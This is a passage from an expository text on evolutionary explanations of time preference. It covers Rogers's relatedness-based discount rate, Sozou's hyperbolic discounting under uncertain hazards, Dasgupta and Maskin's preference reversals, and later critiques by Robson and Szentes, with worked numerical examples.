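For those earlier populations, the problematic assumption is that savers can protect their property and pass it on to their children, as Collins (2011) points out in *Consumption and fitness*. He suggests that differences in the risk of theft could explain differences in saving just as well as climate could. In the illustration, if thieves take 3 per cent of a lineage's capital each year, an extra unit has to yield 0.08 instead of 0.05 to be worth keeping, and the lineage's best amount of capital per head falls from 17.2 to 8.5.

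Chu and colleagues doubt that inherited wealth, such as the dwellings or food stores some animals leave their young, mattered to most human hunter-gatherers. Sharing would have further weakened the link between how much a family saved and how many descendants it had. Robson and Robalino report that bands divide the meat from collaborative hunts almost equally among all their members, so a family that put in extra effort would have fed its competitors' children too.

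Chu and colleagues suggest reading the capital in the model as investment in children's bodies, especially their brains. Hunter-gatherers invest heavily in their children this way, and nobody can steal a skill. But skills die with their owner, so each generation has to invest in them again, and a family cannot accumulate them for its descendants as it can land or herds.

Children may not inherit a parent's disposition to save, even when they receive everything the parent saved. The model leaves out sexual reproduction, and Rogers showed that including it gives parents a reason to discount what their children will receive.

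## Relatedness between parent and child as a source of discounting, 1994

Relatedness between parent and child is one half, so all else being equal, selection should make a mother value a benefit to her child half as much as the same benefit to herself. Rogers converted this into a discount rate. Children come roughly a generation after their parents, and halving once per generation is a little over 2 per cent a year, even in a population that is not growing.

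On average, a mother in a constant population has two children, who together carry one copy of any rare gene of hers, as many as she carries herself. But a meal she sets aside can feed only one of them, and that child may not carry the gene. Hansson and Stuart's model has no such loss because its parents and offspring are genetically identical.

### Hamilton's rule with delay

In 1964 W. D. Hamilton published a rule for when selection favours helping a relative. Suppose a gene leads its bearer, the donor, to accept a cost C so that a relative, the recipient, gains a benefit B. If C and B count equally towards future offspring, the gene spreads when

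rB > C

For a child, this is the twofold requirement described earlier.

A saver's costs and benefits fall at different times, on people of different ages. Rogers had worked out a rule for such cases in a 1993 paper on why women stop having children long before they die. According to *Inclusive fitness and differential productivity across the life course determine intergenerational transfers*, the model in that paper covered how helping kin affects births and deaths, but not the production of goods or their transfer within families. In the 1994 paper, Rogers connects the rule to consumption and interest.

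In Rogers's version, C is a small fall in the donor's chance of surviving a short period now, and B is a small rise in the recipient's chance of surviving a similar period τ years later. The gene spreads when

r × e^(−gτ) × v_R × B > v_D × C

Here v_D is the donor's reproductive value now, and v_R is the recipient's reproductive value when the benefit arrives. Reproductive value appears on both sides because survival contributes to future generations only through the children a person goes on to have. The factor e^(−gτ) is the usual discount for population growth. The probability that the donor lives long enough to perform the act multiplies both the cost and the benefit, so it cancels out. The rule holds for genes that are rare or nearly universal. Rogers notes that there is no theory for the frequencies in between.

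For example, suppose a woman of 30 has a newborn daughter and can give up some of her own safety now to protect the daughter at 20. The mother's reproductive value is 0.55, the daughter's at 20 is 1, and the population grows by 1 per cent a year. Each unit of benefit is multiplied by ½ for relatedness, 0.82 for 20 years of population growth and 1 for the daughter's reproductive value, which gives 0.41. Each unit of cost counts for 0.55. A gene for this sacrifice therefore neither spreads nor declines when the benefit is 1.34 times the cost. Hamilton's original rule requires a ratio of 2, but here the daughter's higher reproductive value makes up for much of the loss from relatedness.

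This break-even ratio is the marginal rate of substitution in fitness:

B/C = e^(gτ) × v_D / (r × v_R)

By Rogers's principle, it should also be the rate at which the woman is willing to make the trade.

### A mother and daughter at the same age

The ratio becomes much simpler if the daughter receives the benefit at the age her mother is now. A mother of 29, say, gives something up so that her newborn daughter will gain at 29. The two reproductive values are then equal and cancel. The delay is one generation, T, and r is one half, so the benefit must be 2e^(gT) times the cost. Someone who discounts at a constant rate ρ requires a ratio of e^(ρT). Setting the two equal gives

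e^(ρT) = 2e^(gT)

ρ = (ln 2)/T + g

Rogers takes T from the population of Taiwan in 1906, where the mean age of childbearing was 28.9 years. With no population growth, the discount rate is 0.693/28.9, or 2.4 per cent a year.

The same rate applies to a grandchild who receives a benefit at the grandmother's present age. Relatedness is one quarter, but the delay is two generations, and (ln 4)/(2T) equals (ln 2)/T. Discounting over whole generations is therefore exponential. Gary Becker and Robert Barro's 1988 model of family dynasties lets parents put any weight on later generations. Rogers argues that in evolutionary equilibrium the weights have to be one half for a child, one quarter for a grandchild, and so on.

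A mother values a benefit to her daughter half as much as the same benefit to herself, whether it arrives next year or in thirty years. Spread over ten years, that loss is equivalent to 6.9 per cent a year, and over thirty years, 2.3 per cent. Relatedness produces a steady discount rate only because benefits in the more distant future go to more distant descendants.

Rogers also uses the formula to predict the long-term real interest rate, which requires further assumptions. The daughter must be as well off at 29 as her mother was, so that an extra unit of food would improve her survival as much as it would have improved her mother's. The mother must also want to transfer something to her, people must be free to borrow and lend, and the return on investments must match the discount rate. Rogers suggests that if the return were higher, larger families would pay for themselves, and the population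 would grow until crowding brought the return down.

He thought 2.4 per cent agreed reasonably well with actual interest rates, but Robson and Szentes (2008) showed in a comment on his paper that the prediction does not follow from the model. It also looks low as a prediction of how individuals discount, since Collins points out that measured rates are typically above 10 per cent a year.

If the population grew at 2 per cent a year, the formula would give 4.4 per cent. Rogers does not expect interest rates to follow population growth, because growth affects the discount rate only by changing which preferences evolve, and genetic change takes many generations. The relevant g is an average over a long stretch of human evolution, which must be close to zero. Generation length also changes slowly, and relatedness between parent and child does not change at all, so he expects the real interest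 rate to stay near 2 per cent.

### When the saver is also the recipient

Rogers's general expression for the discount rate on utility is

ρ = −(ln r)/τ + g

If a woman saves for her own later use, r is 1 because she shares all her genes with her future self, and the logarithm of r is zero. Population growth, g, is then the only remaining source of discounting, so if g is zero there is no discounting for delay.

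That does not make her perfectly patient, because her reproductive value changes as she ages. Suppose it is 1 at age 20 and 0.55 at 30. At 20, she should give up one unit of survival only if she gains at least 1.8 units at 30, a discount rate of 6 per cent a year. Rogers counts this as an effect of age on utility, not as part of ρ. In his formulation, the utility of an extra unit of consumption is proportional to the resulting improvement in survival multiplied by reproductive value. Economic models usually assume that the same consumption gives the same utility at any age, and Rogers finds that assumption incompatible with evolutionary equilibrium.

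After maturity, reproductive value falls for two reasons. Older adults can expect fewer remaining years of life, which is the reason Irving Fisher gave for impatience. Fertility also declines with age, and Rogers believed nobody had discussed its effect on time preference. This decline in fertility produces most of what is distinctive in his results.

Late in reproductive life, the difference in reproductive value between mother and daughter can outweigh relatedness. If a woman of 40 has a reproductive value of 0.12 and her daughter of 15 has a value of 1, a unit of survival is worth 0.12 to the mother's fitness if she keeps it and 0.5 if the daughter gets it. The mother should accept a cost to herself for a benefit to her daughter a quarter as large, even if the benefit comes somewhat later.

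Rogers's formula lacks the death rate μ that appears in the basic result, ρ = g + μ, because he has so far assumed that the saver knows who will receive the benefit and that this person will be alive. Robson and Szentes object that he never considers a recipient who dies first. This is a fair criticism of the formula, but the second version of his model does allow for this possibility.

### An uncertain recipient

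A woman of 20 who saves something to use in twenty years does not know whether she will still be alive then or how many children she will have. In Rogers's second version, the benefit goes to whichever one of the woman and her living descendants would add most to her fitness by receiving it.

A simplified family shows what follows. Suppose reproductive value is 0.7 at birth, 0.9 at age 5, 1 from 10 to 20, 0.8 at 25, 0.55 at 30, 0.3 at 35, 0.12 at 40 and zero from 45. The woman has a child at 25, who has a child at 25 in turn. Everyone survives, and the population is constant. A unit of benefit is then worth the following to the woman at 20:

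| Her age when the benefit arrives | Best recipient | Value at 20 | Average discount rate over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Herself | 1.00 | |
| 30 | Herself | 0.55 | 6.0 per cent |
| 40 | Her child, aged 15 | 0.50 | 1.0 per cent |
| 50 | Her child, aged 25 | 0.40 | 2.2 per cent |
| 60 | Her grandchild, aged 10 | 0.25 | 4.7 per cent |
| 70 | Her grandchild, aged 20 | 0.25 | 0 |

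During her twenties she would keep the benefit herself, and its value falls quickly as her remaining fertility declines. By 40 she has a child in its teens, with nearly all of its own reproduction ahead. The benefit is worth half as much when it goes to the child as it would have been to her at 20, but far more than it would be to her at 40. As the child ages the value falls again, until a grandchild becomes the better recipient. Over the whole fifty years the value falls to one quarter of what it was, an average of 2.8 per cent a year, which is (ln 2)/25. The simple formula gets this average right but does not show how much the discount rate varies along the way.

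Rogers does this calculation for all the families a person might have. He assumes that the number of children born at each age follows a Poisson distribution and that each child survives or dies independently of the others. He follows descendants for five generations, which is enough to reach the ancestor's hundredth year. For each future age, he ranks the possible recipients by the value of giving them the benefit and works out how likely each is to be the highest-ranked one alive. The expected value of the benefit is the average of these values, weighted by those probabilities.

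For example, suppose a woman at 40 can expect an average of 1.5 living teenage children, and a benefit that goes to one of them is worth 0.5. The chance that she has at least one is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 0.78. If she has none, the benefit goes to her, provided she is alive, and is then worth 0.12. If the chance that she is alive is 85 per cent, the expected value is 0.78 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.85 × 0.12, or about 0.41.

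### The discount rates of a woman of 20

Rogers needs birth and death rates for people in prehistory, who left no records. He therefore uses fertility data from populations in which couples do not limit their families to a target size. Women's fertility rises and falls with age in much the same way in almost all such populations, though the total number of births varies a good deal. For his main calculation, he uses fertility figures for women and men from nineteenth-century Mormons in Utah. He takes death rates from a model life table, a standard schedule of deaths by age that demographers use when a population's own records are missing. In his table, life expectancy at birth is 47.5 years for women and 44.5 for men. He scales the births so that the population neither grows nor shrinks.

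For a woman of 20, the calculation gives annual discount rates of 5.9, 5.0, 1.2 and 0.7 per cent over the next four five-year intervals. The simple formula gives 2.5 per cent a year, because mothers' average age at childbirth in these data is 27.98. The table compares the value of a benefit under the two sets of rates.

| Her age when the benefit arrives | Discount rate over the previous five years | Value at 20 | Value from the simple formula |
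|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.9 per cent | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 5.0 per cent | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 35 | 1.2 per cent | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 0.7 per cent | 0.53 | 0.61 |

A benefit twenty years away is worth about 53 per cent as much as the same benefit now, an average discount rate of 3.2 per cent a year. Most of the loss comes in the first ten years. If the woman must already wait until 30, waiting another ten years reduces the remaining value by only 9 per cent.

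Young adults should discount delays of five to ten years most steeply, older adults at intermediate rates, and children under about 13 only slowly. These children's reproductive value is not yet falling, so surviving a dangerous period in a few years' time matters about as much to their fitness as surviving one now. Rogers cites the high crime rates of young adults as support for this age pattern, but young adults may commit more crime for many other reasons.

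Over longer delays, the rates swing about once per generation, as in the simplified family, but the swings become smaller. This is because children are born at different times, and the ages of grandchildren are even more spread out, so the changes of recipient no longer coincide. For delays of more than fifty years, people of every age should discount at roughly 2 per cent a year. The simple formula is therefore a good approximation for the distant future but a poor one for the next ten years of a young adult's life.

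### Age and preference reversal

Rogers found that the curves for people of different present ages lie almost on top of one another. A woman's discount rate for the interval between 30 and 35 is nearly the same whether she considers it at 20 or at 28. We can therefore write the rate as ρ(a), where a is her age during the interval. At any earlier age x, a benefit at age y has the weight

exp(−∫ ρ(a) da), taken from x to y

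When she compares a benefit at age y with one at a later age z, both weights include the discounting from age x to age y, which cancels. Her choice depends only on the rates between y and z, so the passing of time cannot change it.

Suppose two women of 20 discount at the rates in the table, but the first woman's rates depend on her age and the second's on the length of the delay. Each can have 100 units of benefit at 30 or 120 at 35. At 20 both plan to wait for the 120 units, which they value as much as 113 units at 30. At 30 the first woman still waits, but the second now discounts the next five years at 5.9 per cent a year. The 120 units are therefore worth only 89 to her, and she takes the 100.

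The theory that non-constant discounting produces reversals goes back to Robert Strotz's work in 1956. It assumes that the discount rate depends on delay and not on age, so it applies only to the second woman. Rogers concludes that anyone who explains reversals by non-constant rates would also have to show that the pattern stays the same as people get older.

The curves coincide only approximately, so a reversal is still possible between two options that are almost equally good. A woman may also revise her plans at 30 because she has had more children than she expected, but then she is responding to new information, not reversing her preferences. The model does not explain why someone who decides on Monday to diet on Tuesday eats cake when Tuesday comes.

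### Varying the births and deaths

Because nobody knows the birth and death rates of prehistoric people, Rogers repeated the calculation with other figures. He first replaced the life table with two extreme ones. Life expectancy at birth is 20 years for women and 18 for men in one, and 80 for women and 76.6 for men in the other. The discount rates for a 20-year-old woman changed very little.

This is surprising, since one would expect people who are likely to die young to be more impatient. Rogers explains that a population with high mortality can stay constant only if it also has high fertility. Someone who survives thanks to a delayed benefit then has more children, which raises the value of the benefit and almost exactly offsets the risk of not living to receive it.

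The basic result appears to contradict this, because in it a more dangerous environment makes people more impatient if crowding limits births. Part of the difference is that the basic result concerns a person's own later births, which death cancels. In Rogers's model, a child can receive the benefit if the mother has died, and in a population with high fertility there is usually a surviving child. The two models also measure different things, births in one and survival in the other, so their different conclusions about the effect of danger can both be correct.

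Changing the fertility figures mainly changes the age at which impatience peaks. With women's fertility from Utah or from Libya in 1973, the peak comes in the late teens or early twenties. With figures from Taiwan in 1906, or with demographers' standard schedule for populations without family limitation, it comes in the late twenties. In every case young women discount steeply, and their discount rate then fluctuates around 2 per cent before settling close to it.

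The evidence on men is weaker because Rogers found suitable data on fathers' ages for only three populations. Utah Mormon men were most likely to father children in their mid-twenties, while in Libya and among the Turkmen of Persia the peak came at least ten years later. Which of these datasets the model uses hardly affects the discount rates it predicts for women. Men's predicted impatience peaks in their twenties with the Utah data and somewhat later with the other two, but young men are more impatient than old ones in all three cases.

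These checks show that the result does not depend on the details of one population, but they all use the same rule for choosing the recipient. Rogers says several rules would be worth investigating and that he considers only one. His rule always picks the best available recipient, so any other way of choosing among the same people would make a delayed benefit worth less on average and raise the discount rates.

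The list of candidates has the opposite effect, because it includes the saver and the saver's descendants but no brothers or sisters. Rogers acknowledges in a footnote that siblings can matter, since an infant who cries less leaves more of its parents' resources for them. A full sibling is as closely related as a child, and a woman of 20 may well have younger sisters who will be in their prime ten years later, when her own children are still small. Adding siblings to the list could only raise the value of a delayed benefit, and would raise it most for young adults, whose steep discounting is the model's most striking prediction.

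## Hazards, waiting costs and impatience over short delays, from 1998

The steepest discount rate Rogers found for a woman of 20 was 5.9 per cent a year, which reduces a benefit's value by only about 0.1 per cent in a week. People often give up far more than that to avoid a short wait. *Time is money* (Mell, Baumard and André, 2019) cites a comparison by Riis-Vestergaard and Haushofer using data from 53 countries. People valued a reward a year away at 46 per cent less than the same reward now, while average mortality was only 0.148 per cent a year. Mell and colleagues put mortality's share of the discounting at 0.13 per cent. Dividing 0.148 by 46 gives about 0.3 per cent, but either way mortality leaves almost all of the impatience unexplained.

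Impatience over seconds, days or months must have causes other than births and deaths. It can still be adaptive, because a reward may disappear before anyone collects it, or because someone who gets it sooner can start using it sooner.

### A hazard of unknown size

In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), Dasgupta and Maskin imagine a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may strip the bush first. If the crows arrive at a constant hazard rate λ, the chance that the berries are still there after time t is e^(−λt), so the bird should discount them exponentially at the rate λ.

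In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou asked what happens if the hazard is constant but the individual does not know how high it is. Suppose that low hazards are more likely than high ones, and that the probability density of λ is exponential with mean k:

f(λ) = (1/k) e^(−λ/k)

The chance that the reward survives is then the average of e^(−λt) over all possible hazards. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, give the result, which takes one line to derive:

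∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

The integral from zero to infinity gives the hyperbola that psychologists fit to choices. Its steepness, k, is here the average hazard.

A simpler case shows why the curve flattens. Suppose half of all food stores are safe and the rest are risky, and thieves find half of the remaining risky ones each day. An animal that cannot tell them apart loses 25 per cent of its stores on the first day, 17 per cent of the remainder on the second and 10 per cent on the third. The loss rate falls because the risky stores disappear early, so a store that has lasted is probably safe.

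The discount curve is an exact hyperbola only if the hazard follows an exponential distribution. Tannira and Bettencourt give a more general curve, (1 + kt/n)^(−n), for hazards that follow a gamma distribution with mean k and shape n. Sozou's exponential distribution is the case n = 1. As n rises, the hazard becomes less uncertain and the curve approaches exponential discounting.

### Why learning prevents a reversal

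We can see whether an unknown hazard makes people change their minds by returning to the earlier choice between 10 coins on day 10 and 15 coins on day 12, again with k = 1 per day. This time, a single event, such as the payer leaving town, would cancel both offers. The table gives the expected number of coins and adds a nearer pair of dates for comparison.

| Choice | 10 coins | 15 coins | Better option |
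|---|---|---|---|
| On day 0, coins due on days 0 and 2 | 10 | 5 | 10 coins |
| On day 0, coins due on days 10 and 12 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 15 coins |
| On day 10, coins due on days 10 and 12, after learning from the wait | 10 | 12.7 | 15 coins |
| On day 10, coins due on days 10 and 12, with no learning | 10 | 5 | 10 coins |

Sozou's theory explains why, on day 0, the individual is impatient about the near pair and patient about the distant pair. But if the payer is still in town on day 10, the hazard is probably low. Its expected value has fallen from 1 per day to k/(1 + 10k), or about 0.09 per day, so the individual should keep waiting.

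The individual's preference reverses only if they ignore this evidence and apply the original curve afresh on day 10. That curve is for an offer someone has just come across, so it is wrong for one that has already lasted ten days. Using it here means taking 10 coins instead of an expected 12.7.

Dasgupta and Maskin argue that Sozou's model predicts people will become more determined to wait as the date approaches, which is the opposite of a reversal. In the example their determination stays the same, because the later offer is worth 1.27 times the earlier one on both day 0 and day 10. It would grow if each offer could vanish separately, since the survival of both would be stronger evidence of a low hazard. A known hazard that falls over time doesn't produce a reversal either.

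Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, tested whether people's beliefs follow Sozou's curve. They asked 31 students in Tokyo to choose between hypothetical sums of money at delays from a week to 25 years, and then to estimate their chance of receiving the delayed sums. A hyperbola fitted these estimates better than an exponential did, and students whose confidence fell faster with delay also discounted more steeply. But a measure of how strongly each student marked down delayed money for its uncertainty did not correlate significantly with discounting. Takahashi and colleagues concluded that caution about the future does not fully account for impatience. The students gave their estimates after making their choices, so some may have adjusted their estimates to fit those choices.

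### Rewards that may come early

Dasgupta and Maskin get a real reversal by making the date of the reward uncertain. Berries have a likely ripening date but may ripen sooner. Suppose the blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The raspberries are worth 10 units of food and are likely to ripen on day 10, and the blackberries are worth 15 units and are likely to ripen on day 20. Viewed from day 0, each bush has a 4 per cent chance of ripening on any given day before its likely date. Crows arrive at a hazard rate h of 0.1 per day.

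If neither bush has ripened by day t, the chance per day of early ripening becomes q = 0.04/(1 − 0.04t). For a bush worth V with s days left until its likely date, the expected food is

V × [q(1 − e^(−hs))/h + (1 − qs)e^(−hs)]

The first term in the brackets covers early ripening, and the second covers ripening on the likely date. For the two bushes this gives:

| Day | Raspberries | Blackberries |
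|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| 9 | 9.1 | 7.8 |

The bird should start at the blackberries and move to the raspberries between day 5 and day 6. Each day that passes brings both meals closer, which adds the same value to both bushes when they are equally valuable. But each day without ripe fruit removes some of the chance of an early meal, and this loss is greater at the blackberry bush because its meal is bigger. If both bushes always ripened exactly on their likely dates, the raspberries would be the better choice throughout.

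This change of mind benefits the bird, so a bird that understood its situation would not want to prevent it. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that reversals become mistakes when animals have the same urges in unusual situations. They assume that an animal can see how large a reward is and roughly when it will come, but not how likely the reward is to come early. Selection can then adapt the animal's urges only to the average case.

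Suppose an experimenter delivers 10 units of food on day 10 or 15 on day 20, always on time and with no risk of loss. The bird should choose the 15 units and wait. If it gave in to its urge to switch on day 6, it would get a third less food. If delivery were punctual but crows were still around, the 10 units would be better from the start, so switching to them would not be a mistake.

An animal could learn from repeated experience to block the urge, and pigeons in some experiments do learn to disable the option of switching. Dasgupta and Maskin find it puzzling that evolution has not produced a way to turn the urge off once an animal has learned that the urge is harmful. They suggest that this may be too hard to evolve, or that learning to commit oneself works well enough.

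The argument also covers unpleasant tasks. In an example by O'Donoghue and Rabin, someone plans in February to do seven hours of tax work on 1 April, but as that day approaches would rather do eight hours on 15 April. The early event here is having to do the work sooner than expected. Each day that passes without it makes an early start on either task less likely. This improves the outlook more for the eight-hour task, because starting it early would be worse than starting the seven-hour task early.

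Not every kind of uncertainty produces the reversal. If the raspberries might ripen early this week but the blackberries could not, a week without ripe fruit would lower the bird's expectations only for the raspberries. The bird might then become more patient. A species whose usual food arrives this way need not show reversals at all.

### Ageing and the precision of feelings

*Augmented discounting* (Sozou and Seymour, 2003) linked time preference with ageing. Tannira and Bettencourt list the paper among the life-history models in which patience is greatest in middle age.

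Learning about an unknown hazard can help produce this pattern. Suppose each person faces an outside risk of death that stays constant throughout life, and at 20 expects it to be 4 per cent a year. Ageing adds 0.3 percentage points at 20, and this amount doubles every ten years. Surviving to 35 is evidence that the outside risk is low, so the person should then expect it to be 2.5 per cent, while ageing adds about 0.8. The total expected risk falls from 4.3 per cent at 20 to 3.3 per cent at 35, then rises to 6.3 per cent at 60. These rates may help explain how impatience changes with age, but they are far too low to explain impatience over a week.

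In *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, Netzer (2009) models hedonic utility, the pleasure that guides an individual's choices, without relying on hazards. Netzer shows that selection should make this pleasure rise most steeply where choices are frequent and mistakes reduce fitness most.

An animal's sense of how rewards differ is like a ruler with a limited number of marks. Packing the marks into one stretch makes measurement finer there and coarser elsewhere. An animal that chooses between nearby meals every day and rarely faces a choice about next year gains most from telling nearby meals apart. A small difference today can then feel as important as a large difference next year. Netzer uses the model to explain why short-run and long-run interests conflict and lead people to go back on their plans. In the model, this inconsistency is a by-product of feelings that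 selection has shaped for the most common choices and those where mistakes do the most harm, so it can persist even when every reward is certain.

### What waiting costs

An animal that waits for food may burn energy or miss other meals. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that these losses can explain why people and animals seem more patient about large rewards. Suppose an animal loses 3 units of food by waiting. It does better to take 5 units now than to wait for 7, but better to wait for 70 than to take 50 now.

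A reward in hand can also produce further gains. Story and colleagues show that the shape of the discount curve depends on whether the owner can reinvest those gains. If a unit earns a fixed amount each day and the owner cannot reinvest it, the curve is the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt). If the owner can reinvest, the gains compound and the curve is exponential.

Mell and colleagues build this cost into a life-history model. An individual has a stock of capital, w, which includes its body and things like shelter or skills. More capital lets it produce more, with diminishing returns. It can use what it produces for growth or reproduction. Because crowding limits births, selection favours the highest lifetime reproduction. The best plan is to grow as fast as possible and then switch entirely to reproduction.

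If mortality does not depend on capital, the discount rate on resources during growth is p′(w), the extra yearly output from one more unit of capital. After growth stops, the discount rate equals mortality. Growth stops when p′(w) equals mortality, so the discount rate does not jump, and it is never the sum of the two. A growing animal that dies before breeding gains nothing from an earlier or a later meal, so the risk of death does not affect its choice between them.

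As an illustration, let yearly output be √w, let mortality be 5 per cent a year, and let an individual start life with 1 unit of capital:

| Age | Capital | Discount rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 per cent |
| 2 | 4 | 25 per cent |
| 8 | 25 | 10 per cent |
| 18, when growth stops | 100 | 5 per cent |

During growth, the value to a newborn of a unit of food at age t is 1/(1 + t/2). This is the same curve as Sozou's, although the food is not at risk. The discount rate depends on age, as in Rogers's model, so it causes no preference reversals.

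Mell and colleagues use the model to explain why poorer people tend to discount more steeply. An individual born with 25 units of capital would start with a discount rate of 10 per cent a year instead of 50, because extra resources would add less to its output. But an individual in an environment where capital is only half as productive would also be more patient, starting at 25 per cent. Deprivation can therefore make people more or less patient, depending on its form. Mell and colleagues infer from the observed impatience of poor people that deprivation usually means starting with little rather than living where little can be improved. This is plausible, but they chose the interpretation to fit the data. Testing it would require measuring how much extra resources benefit the people concerned.

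In the model, adults have stopped growing and discount only at their mortality rate, but mortality fell far short of explaining the discounting in the 53 countries. Mell and colleagues reply that people go on acquiring skills, houses and other assets throughout their lives. That could keep the cost of waiting high, but they do not estimate whether it would be enough to explain a 46 per cent discount. The model also predicts that people born with more capital will have children earlier, which they acknowledge does not match data on age at first birth.

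### Comparing growth with discounting

Tannira and Bettencourt place these explanations in a single rule: wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and collect it when the two are equal. If R(t) is the size of the reward at time t and ρ is the discount rate, one should wait as long as

R′(t)/R(t) > ρ

Their simplest example is a reward that grows by the same amount each period, so R(t) = t. Its proportional growth rate is 1/t, which falls as the reward gets larger. With a discount rate of 0.05, the best time to collect is when 1/t = 0.05, which is at t = 20.

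| Available now, at time | Could collect later, at time | Growth in the reward | Growth needed to justify waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 5.00 times | 2.72 times | Wait |
| 5 | 60 | 12.00 times | 15.64 times | Collect now |
| 15 | 20 | 1.33 times | 1.28 times | Wait |
| 20 | 25 | 1.25 times | 1.28 times | Collect now |

The same person waits five periods in the third case and refuses to in the fourth, with no change in the discount rate. This is not a preference reversal, because the person would make the same choice between collecting at 20 and at 25 however far in advance they considered it. An observer who ignored the growth of the reward could easily conclude that the person had become less patient.

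In this framework, the crows raise the discount rate, while spoilage lowers the reward's growth rate. An observer who sees only choices cannot tell the two effects apart, so someone with no time preference will look impatient about food that loses a tenth of its value each day. Risk can also make someone look impatient. Tannira and Bettencourt show that if a reward's growth fluctuates randomly, a cautious person should subtract ησ²/2 from its average growth rate, where σ measures the fluctuations and η is the person's aversion to risk. With average growth of 8 per cent a year, σ of 0.3 and η of 2, the deduction is 9 percentage points, so even someone with a discount rate of zero should collect at once.

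Poverty can strengthen this effect. If people need a minimum amount to survive, someone with 10 per cent more than the minimum is 11 times as averse to proportional risks as a rich person with the same η. Impatience measured among the very poor may therefore reflect how little they can lose before falling below that minimum.

The rule combines hazards and waiting costs in one calculation, but it can fit almost any choice if one can freely choose the reward's assumed growth rate. Tannira and Bettencourt argue that effects on the growth of rewards can be much larger than mortality over short periods, but they do not estimate how much of people's measured impatience these effects explain. They recommend that experiments vary the growth, volatility and perishability of rewards separately from the risk of losing them. Their paper does not derive the kind of present bias that gives extra weight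 to the immediate present.

### Preferences or available options

Robson and Samuelson object that Sozou, and Dasgupta and Maskin, start from the wrong evolutionary goal. Both models assume that selection maximises total consumption without discounting, whereas a model based on population growth would discount later consumption even if every reward were certain. This matters over a lifetime, but if the population grows by 1 per cent a year, a week's delay reduces a reward's value by only about 0.02 per cent. The objection does not apply to Mell and colleagues, whose model starts from lifetime reproduction.

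Robson and Samuelson also object that Dasgupta and Maskin build features of the available options into preferences. Economists normally keep the two separate. Preferences rank the possible outcomes, and the situation determines which outcomes are possible and how likely they are. A blackbird that leaves the blackberries because they may not ripen soon still values later food as much as before. If theorists may put any past risk into preferences, they can explain almost any behaviour. Robson and Samuelson accept that evolution may have given people such preferences, but first want to know whether the assumption is necessary.

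Dasgupta and Maskin could reply that animals, by assumption, cannot observe the chance of early ripening, so their inherited urges have to reflect the average chance their ancestors faced. If animals could observe that chance, Dasgupta and Maskin would expect selection to have given them the ability to choose correctly, and there would be no inconsistency to explain.

The assumption may also be harder to avoid than Robson and Samuelson suggest. Their explanation of present bias, which relies on shocks that many individuals share, ties discounting to age and so rules out preference reversals, such as when someone plans in February to do their taxes on 1 April and then puts them off. Observing people who have good reason to trust a guaranteed payment date could help show where impatience comes from. If their impatience disappears, they were responding to the risks of the situation, and if it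 persists, it is more likely to be part of their preferences.

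## Corrections to the theory of transfers between generations, 2008 to 2012

Rogers had argued that when parents make choices for their children that span decades, relatedness of one half makes them discount the future at a little over 2 per cent a year, and that long-term interest rates should match. In their 2008 comment, Robson and Szentes accepted the idea of deriving utility from reproduction but rejected this figure.

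Part of their case needs only arithmetic. Suppose two mothers, aged 20 and 30, can each save for a newborn daughter, who will receive the savings when she reaches her mother's present age. In a constant population, each mother should give up one unit only if her daughter gets at least two. Savings double in 20 years at an interest rate of 3.5 per cent a year and in 30 years at 2.3 per cent, so no single rate can leave both mothers indifferent. At 3 per cent, the younger mother's unit would grow to only 1.8, and she would save nothing in this way. The older mother's would grow to 2.5, and she would want to save more. Rogers's 2.4 per cent is right only for a mother of about 29.

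### A family with three ages

Robson and Szentes built a small example to find out what mothers would do instead. Everyone survives to age one and lives to three at most. At each of the ages one, two and three, people pair off with someone their own age, and each couple has two children. Only two-year-olds have any food, one unit each. A two-year-old can eat it, which raises her chance of living to three, or give some to her two newborns. The newborns store their share, which grows by an interest factor R, and eat it at age one, which raises their chance of living to two.

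A gene sets the amount s that a two-year-old puts aside. She cannot tell which of her children carry the gene, so on average half of what she saves feeds a child without it. In evolutionary equilibrium, saving slightly more must cost the gene as much through her own survival as it gains through her children's:

P₂′(1−s) × v(3) = ½ × R × P₁′(Rs) × v(2)/λ

P₁ and P₂ are the chances of surviving from age one to two and from age two to three, and a prime marks the increase in that chance from one more unit of food. v(2) and v(3) are the reproductive values of a two-year-old and a three-year-old, and λ is the population's growth factor.

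Suppose, for example, that P₁ = 0.2 + 0.4√c and P₂ = 0.5√c, where c is the food eaten, and that stored food neither grows nor spoils, so R is 1. In equilibrium, a two-year-old saves 19.5 per cent of her food, and the population multiplies by 1.25 each period. At the margin, she gives up one unit so that her children can share one unit. Under Rogers's formula for same-age transfers, she would give up that unit only if her children received at least 2λ, or about 2.5 units. She accepts less because her children have nothing else to eat at age one. The return a parent should demand therefore depends on relatedness, on how hungry parent and child are, and on how food affects their survival.

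### Children who start life unequal

Rogers used Fisher's reproductive value, which treats all newborns as equal. In this example, children of two-year-olds inherit food and have a 38 per cent chance of surviving from age one to age two, while children of one- and three-year-olds inherit nothing and have a 20 per cent chance.

Robson and Szentes therefore use a generalised reproductive value, which measures how much of the distant future population descends from one individual of a given type, relative to one individual of another type. Here a newborn's type depends on its mother's age. With sexual reproduction, we trace copies of a rare gene instead of whole individuals.

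To calculate the values, we use the same rule as for Fisher's measure, but count each birth at the value of that type of newborn:

v(2) = value of a newborn with food + P₂ × v(3)/λ

v(3) = value of a newborn without food

With the numbers above, a newborn with food is worth 17 per cent more than one without. A three-year-old is worth 65 per cent as much as a two-year-old. By Fisher's measure the figure is 74 per cent, because that measure values her children the same as the children of a two-year-old.

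A mother who followed Fisher's measure would overrate her own survival to three and save only 16 per cent of her food. Mutants that saved more would spread. Robson and Szentes show that, in their example, the error leads to too little saving whatever the exact survival functions. The size of the error depends on how much children's prospects vary with their parents' age. If every child had the same start in life, the two measures would agree.

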